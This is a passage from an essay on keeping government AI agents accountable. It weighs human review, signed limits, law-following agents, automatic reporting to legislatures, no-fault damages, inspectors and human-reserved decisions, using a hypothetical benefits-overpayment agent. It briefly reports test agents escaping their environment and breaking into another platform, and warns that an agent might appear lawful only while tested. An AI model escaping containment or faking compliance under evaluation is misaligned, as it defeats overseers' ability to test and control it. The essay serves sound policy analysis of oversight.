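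Green gives a clearer example from government. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time, but he blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green argues that oversight rules let leaders praise the algorithm, and their own wisdom in adopting it, when things go well, and punish the people operating it when things go badly.

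One answer is to design the reviewer's job properly. GMU CARE recommends specifying in advance which actions need review, what the reviewer must know, what authority they have and what happens if they are away. It would be fair to blame a reviewer for a careless approval if they had enough time and real authority, but if the agency allows three minutes a file, it would be fairer to blame whoever set that limit.

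### Signed instructions

Santoro uses the term "oversight fallacy" for the habit of attaching accountability to results when officials made the important choices much earlier. He imagines a city that lets an AI platform balance costs, environmental targets and performance. Infrastructure investment shifts towards districts that already do well. Police patrols increase where officers have recorded the most incidents, which leads officers to record even more there. Every step follows from goals the city approved, so a reviewer would find nothing to correct.

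Santoro wants public authorities to decide in advance what a system may optimise, which data it may use, and when it must consult a person or pause. Requiring a leader or senior official to sign those limits would also establish who answers for them. For the overpayment agent, the minister might sign a page stating that the agent must write to households 28 days before taking any money, that he accepts an error rate of up to 1%, and that the agent must stop if more than 2% of households object. It would then stop if 250 of the 400 wrongly charged households objected.

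American presidents already have to approve each covert operation in a written "finding", normally before it starts, and inform the intelligence committees in Congress. Congress tightened these rules in 1991, after the Iran–Contra affair. In December 1985 President Reagan had signed a finding that retroactively approved the CIA's part in a missile shipment to Iran. John Poindexter, his national security adviser, later testified that he had torn it up to spare the president embarrassment. Poindexter also said he had deliberately not told Reagan that profits from the arms sales were going to rebels in Nicaragua. The affair suggests that somebody outside the executive should keep a copy of anything a leader signs, and it shows that a leader who signs is approving only what he or she was told about.

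A leader could also sign something he doesn't understand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a tracing condition, which requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to a human who understood it and could influence it. A signature proves only that the leader could influence the system. Officials could attach the test results and a list of known faults, which would at least stop him from claiming ignorance later. A minister who signed beneath a warning about back payments would be in the same position as the minister who knew about the 3% error rate.

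The minister might respond by keeping the signed page vague, especially since people seem to blame a user less when an AI chose the method. The rule could discourage this by forbidding the agent to do anything the page does not authorise. A vague page would then delay the programme instead of protecting him. Santoro also separates political mistakes, such as valuing savings over fairness, from administrative ones, such as poor calibration. The minister could sign for the trade-offs and the head of the agency for the testing, so that neither could blame the other.

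### Agents that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* proposes that agents in high-stakes government jobs should have to refuse illegal orders, and should not use illegal methods to carry out legal ones. Current models can read statutes and court decisions directly, so an agent could reason about much more law than the few laws earlier scholars imagined programmers translating into code. An agency could deploy an agent only if the agent first reached a minimum score on a test of its obedience to the law.

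The proposal relies on testing agents in advance because punishment afterwards works poorly against governments, which have immunities and can hide what their agents did. It also suggests ways to enforce the rule. Courts could cancel directives issued by agents that don't follow the law. Government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacks a certificate of good behaviour, and Congress could require the government to run its agents on chips that accept only certified ones.

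A law-following agent would refuse an order to collect only from districts that voted for the opposition. If it understood the law correctly, it would also refuse to take money without the required notice. It would probably still send the 400 wrong demands, because it would believe the households owed the money. It would also carry out a cruel but legal order, which a caseworker might resist.

An agent's refusal also has less effect than a person's. Richardson's resignation showed the whole country that something was wrong, but an agent's refusal may appear only in a log. The leader could reword the order until the agent complied, or give it to a different agent. The rule would therefore work much better if agents had to report their refusals to someone outside the executive.

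Getting an AI agent to know the law is probably easier than getting it to obey the law. According to LawAI, OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades in law school exams in spring 2025, whereas GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022. But *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) warns that an agent might only appear lawful while someone is testing it.

The law may also be inadequate. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that legislators wrote existing laws for humans, and that some actions are harmless when a person does them but not when an AI does them at enormous speed or scale. For example, an official who reads one claimant's public social media posts does little harm, but an agent that reads every claimant's posts every day has created a surveillance system, perhaps without breaking any law.

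*Law-Following AI* suggests that the most significant objection to testing may be that it would stop governments from adopting AI quickly. It replies only that careful design could probably deal with this, and that the work remains to be done. One option would be to require testing only where abuse is most dangerous, such as in the police, prisons, intelligence services and armed forces. That would be a sensible start, though it might leave out the benefits agency.

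### Who decides what the law requires?

An agent that followed its own reading of the law might reach conclusions that hardly any lawyer shares, and then act on them in thousands of cases. *Law-Following AI* favors having the agent predict what a court would decide, much as American federal judges do when they have to guess how a state's highest court would rule. The agent would have to disregard possibilities such as a bribed judge or a presidential pardon, which would not make its action legal.

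Predicting how courts would rule doesn't help with the many rules on executive power that are unlikely ever to reach a court. In the United States, the president normally decides what these rules mean for the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's lawyers. A statute that required agents to refuse an order the president considered legal might therefore intrude on his constitutional powers. If agents had to accept his lawyers' view instead, they would refuse only orders that those lawyers thought illegal.

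Giving judges the last word is risky because one trial judge could change the behaviour of every government AI agent. *Law-Following AI* suggests sending disputes about the law governing these agents to a panel of trial judges chosen at random from around the country. Congress already sends some election cases to three-judge panels because the public needs to accept the result.

LawAI adds that developers would have to choose how an agent interprets the law, such as whether it follows a statute's literal words or its purpose. Participants in its 2025 workshop also worried about perfect obedience, because people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support. These difficulties are much smaller when an order is plainly illegal. An agent could refuse those orders and send doubtful ones to human lawyers, if someone outside the executive could see how often it did so and what the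 lawyers replied.

### Automatic reports, subpoenas and court orders

O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether developers could build government agents that report wrongdoing to Congress, update its committees in real time, and automatically comply with subpoenas and court orders. They raise these as research questions, not finished proposals. For the overpayment programme, the agent might send a committee weekly totals of demands, complaints and refunds, and an alert when forty households submit the same kind of document. The committee would then know about the payslips even if the minister had told the agent not to bother him with complaints.

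Committees might receive more reports than they could read. American banks and other financial businesses send the Treasury more than four million reports of suspicious activity a year, and a parliamentary committee has only a few staff. Totals and thresholds would be more useful than an alert about every doubtful case, and would do less damage if an agent raised a false alarm.

An agent can report only what it or its operators detect. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. GMU CARE reports that OpenAI took about ten days to connect the break-in to its own models. The agent in the overpayment programme has not detected that it is misreading back payments, so it can count the complaints but cannot report the mistake causing them.

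If agents complied with subpoenas automatically, an executive could not delay until the public lost interest. But the executive would also lose the chance to object, and some objections are justified, such as when a log contains military secrets or the medical records of people who have nothing to do with the inquiry. The agent could instead send a sealed copy of the log to a court as soon as the subpoena arrived, and a judge could decide later what the committee may see. The executive could still argue for secrecy but could not destroy the evidence. O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether another AI system could audit a government agent without revealing sensitive information.

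A court order can be easier to automate when it only requires an agency to stop something. An agent could end its deductions within seconds of verifying the judge's signature. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally can't issue orders that protect people outside the case, so the agent might have to stop deductions only for the households that sued. Many orders are less precise. If a judge told the agency to "avoid undue hardship", the agent would have to interpret the order, and the minister might be able to influence that interpretation.

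### Damages without proof of fault

Under existing law, people who want compensation from the government often have to find a human who was careless. *Law-Following AI* describes a case in which replacing that human with an AI agent could leave the victim without compensation. A prisoner needs daily medicine to save his sight. The warden, angry that the prisoner insulted a guard, forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. He can sue a human warden under section 1983, and the state will probably pay. If the warden is an AI agent, he can't sue it, because it is not a person. The medical staff are not liable because the agent deceived them, and the state may be immune.

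*Law-Following AI* suggests that Congress could let people sue the federal government when lawless AI agents under its control harm them. A broader rule would have the state pay whenever an agent's unlawful decision caused loss, even if no one was careless. Under that rule, the 400 households would have to show that their demands were wrong, but would not have to show how the mistake happened.

West Germany passed a law of this kind in 1981. When an authority used a technical system instead of people to exercise public power, the law treated a failure of the system as the authority's breach of duty if the same failure by a person would have been a breach. The Constitutional Court struck the law down the next year because the federal parliament had no power to legislate on the subject, so nobody knows how it would have worked. French courts can order the state to pay compensation even when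 it is not at fault, if a public measure puts an abnormal burden on a few people for everyone's benefit, which is much like the position of the 400 households.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that compensating victims quickly is difficult even when no one is arguing about blame. In December 2020 the government promised €30,000 to every parent it had wronged. Tens of thousands of people applied, and officials still had to decide who qualified, so many waited years for a full settlement.

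In theory, a duty to pay also makes agencies more careful. Suppose each wrong demand costs the agency £500 in compensation, so the 400 mistakes cost £200,000. If a £5 check on each household would prevent 300 of them, the agency could spend £50,000 to save £150,000. But the legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued in *Making Government Pay* (2000) that governments respond to votes rather than money. Taxpayers pay the £200,000, and a minister whose programme recovers £10 million may accept the expense.

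An agency would find compensation harder to ignore if the money came from its own budget. The US Treasury pays most judgments against the federal government from a central fund. Since October 2003, agencies have had to repay that fund for discrimination and whistleblower cases, and Congress could extend the rule to cases involving AI agents. An agency might also recover some of the cost from its supplier if the contract made the supplier liable. But compensation doesn't require anyone to explain what happened, and a government could pay all 400 households to avoid a hearing.

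### Approval by the legislature and a specialist inspector

Green would replace rules on human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to explain in a written report why an algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. It would then publish the report, and could use the system only after public review and approval. Rozenshtein similarly suggests that the executive should need permission from Congress to deploy highly capable AI.

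Some American cities, including Oakland and San Francisco, require police to get approval from elected representatives before they use new surveillance technology. Voters can weaken such rules, as San Francisco's did in 2024 when they allowed police to use new surveillance technology for a year before seeking approval. A president could also veto a federal law of this kind, as Rozenshtein acknowledges, or interpret it narrowly and keep some systems classified.

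Approving an agent once is not enough, because its supplier may change the model a month later and oversight units often stop watching a system after they approve it. Some of the German officials interviewed by Schmitz and colleagues admitted to shrinking or censoring their plans before showing them to those units. Schmitz and colleagues think the departments using an agent should do much of the continuous supervision, but these departments have little technical skill and say they are already overworked.

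Rozenshtein therefore also proposes an independent inspector general for AI, with technical experts and access to classified systems. The inspector could rerun cases, read logs and question the engineers. He warns that inspectors can become too close to the agencies they inspect, and the president can dismiss them.

A case from 2019 shows both the value and the weakness of such a post. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, received a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president and judged it credible and urgent. The law required the acting director of national intelligence to pass such complaints to Congress within seven days, but he withheld this one after the Justice Department advised that the law did not apply. Atkinson told the intelligence committees that the complaint existed, and they received it within weeks. Trump dismissed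 him the following April. An automatic reporting system might have followed the Justice Department's advice and not notified the committees.

The inspector could work for the legislature instead. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. Britain's chief public auditor is an officer of the House of Commons. In the United States, however, an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power (*Bowsher v. Synar*, 1986). Such an inspector could therefore expose an unlawful agent but would have to ask a court or Congress to stop it.

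### Decisions kept for humans

A legislature could also forbid agents to make certain decisions. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Germany bars full automation of decisions that involve discretion. In civilian programmes, the best candidates for a ban are irreversible decisions and those that require judgement about a person's circumstances.

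In the overpayment programme, the agent could calculate debts and write to all 10,000 households, but only a caseworker could take money from a household that objected. Suppose 600 object, including 250 of the 400 that owe nothing. At half an hour per case, caseworkers would need 300 hours to decide the objections, compared with 5,000 for every case. They could catch up to 250 of the mistakes and would probably notice that those files had something in common. The other 150 households that owe nothing, some of which never opened the letter, would still lose money.

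This arrangement differs from a human in the loop because the agent does not decide contested cases first. Green argues that if an algorithm leaves out something essential to a decision, asking a person to correct for it afterwards is unlikely to help. It is better to improve the algorithm or stop using it for that decision.

*Law-Following AI* is sceptical of a wider ban on government agents because agents could improve public services, governments may need trusted AI systems to supervise others, and a country that refused to use agents might fall behind its rivals. These are good reasons not to ban agents everywhere, but they hardly show that a benefits agency can't spare 300 hours.

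The greater danger is that caseworkers remain formally responsible for decisions but stop making them. An agency could lose half its caseworkers and give the rest twice as many files, until they just copied the agent's calculations. The law could set a minimum time for each case and require agencies to publish how often caseworkers disagree with the agent. A disagreement rate close to zero would suggest either that the agent was excellent or that caseworkers had stopped reading the files.

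### What each arrangement would restore

The officials whom agents replace could refuse, explain a case, testify, report wrongdoing and take blame. The table shows how much of this each arrangement would bring back, and what could happen if the leader controlled the people meant to check him.

| Arrangement | Refuse | Explain a case | Testify about superiors | Report wrongdoing | Take blame | If the executive controls the overseers |
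|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Yes, with enough time and authority | Only if the reviewer read the file | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes, often unfairly | The leader replaces reviewers who say no |
| Signed instructions | An official can refuse to sign | No, only the goals | Only if an official signs for the leader | No | Yes, whoever signed | The signed copy may disappear |
| Law-following agents | Illegal orders only | No | No | Only if they must report refusals | No | The leader's lawyers decide what is illegal |
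| Automatic reports and compliance | Only when a court orders a stop | No | No, but they supply records | Only problems someone thought of in advance | No | The leader changes what the agent reports |
| Damages without fault | No | No | No | No | The state pays, but no individual does | Courts can still award money |
| Legislative approval and an inspector | The legislature can, before launch | No, only the choice of system | The inspector can question whoever is left | Yes | They can show who deserves it | The leader dismisses the inspector, but the legislature keeps its vote |
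| Decisions kept for humans | Yes, in those cases | Yes, in those cases | Yes, if they dealt with superiors | Yes | Yes | The leader appoints loyal staff, but still needs their cooperation |

When agents decide cases alone, no arrangement restores the testimony of a subordinate who watched the leader at work. An inspector can question the engineers and a court can read the signed instructions, but neither would learn from them that the minister had joked about the election. These arrangements also wouldn't bring back a caseworker who refuses a legal order because it is cruel.

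If the executive controls the overseers, the arrangements that depend on courts and the legislature are the hardest to disable, because a president who can dismiss an inspector still can't dismiss the judges who award damages or the members of Congress who vote on a new system. That protection is weak if his party controls Congress and defers to him, and it disappears where the ruler also chooses the judges and legislators. Keeping decisions for humans still has some value there, because even a ruler who appoints everyone has to find people willing to carry out his orders.
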